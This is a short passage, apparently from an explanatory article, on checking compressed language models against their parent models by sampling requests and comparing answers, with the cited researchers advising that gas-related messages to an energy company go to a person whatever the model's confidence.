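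These are small quantized models, and Khan and Allan Kevin T did not test pruned ones. Disagreement between a pruned copy and its parent is mainly useful during the trial period. Once the copy is in service, running the parent on every request would cancel the savings, and the company might as well use the parent's answer. The company can still run the parent on a random sample of requests to see whether the rate of changed answers is rising.

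Khan and Allan Kevin T advise against relying on any of these scores alone when a system needs guarantees. The energy company could instead send every message that mentions gas to a person, however confident the model is.
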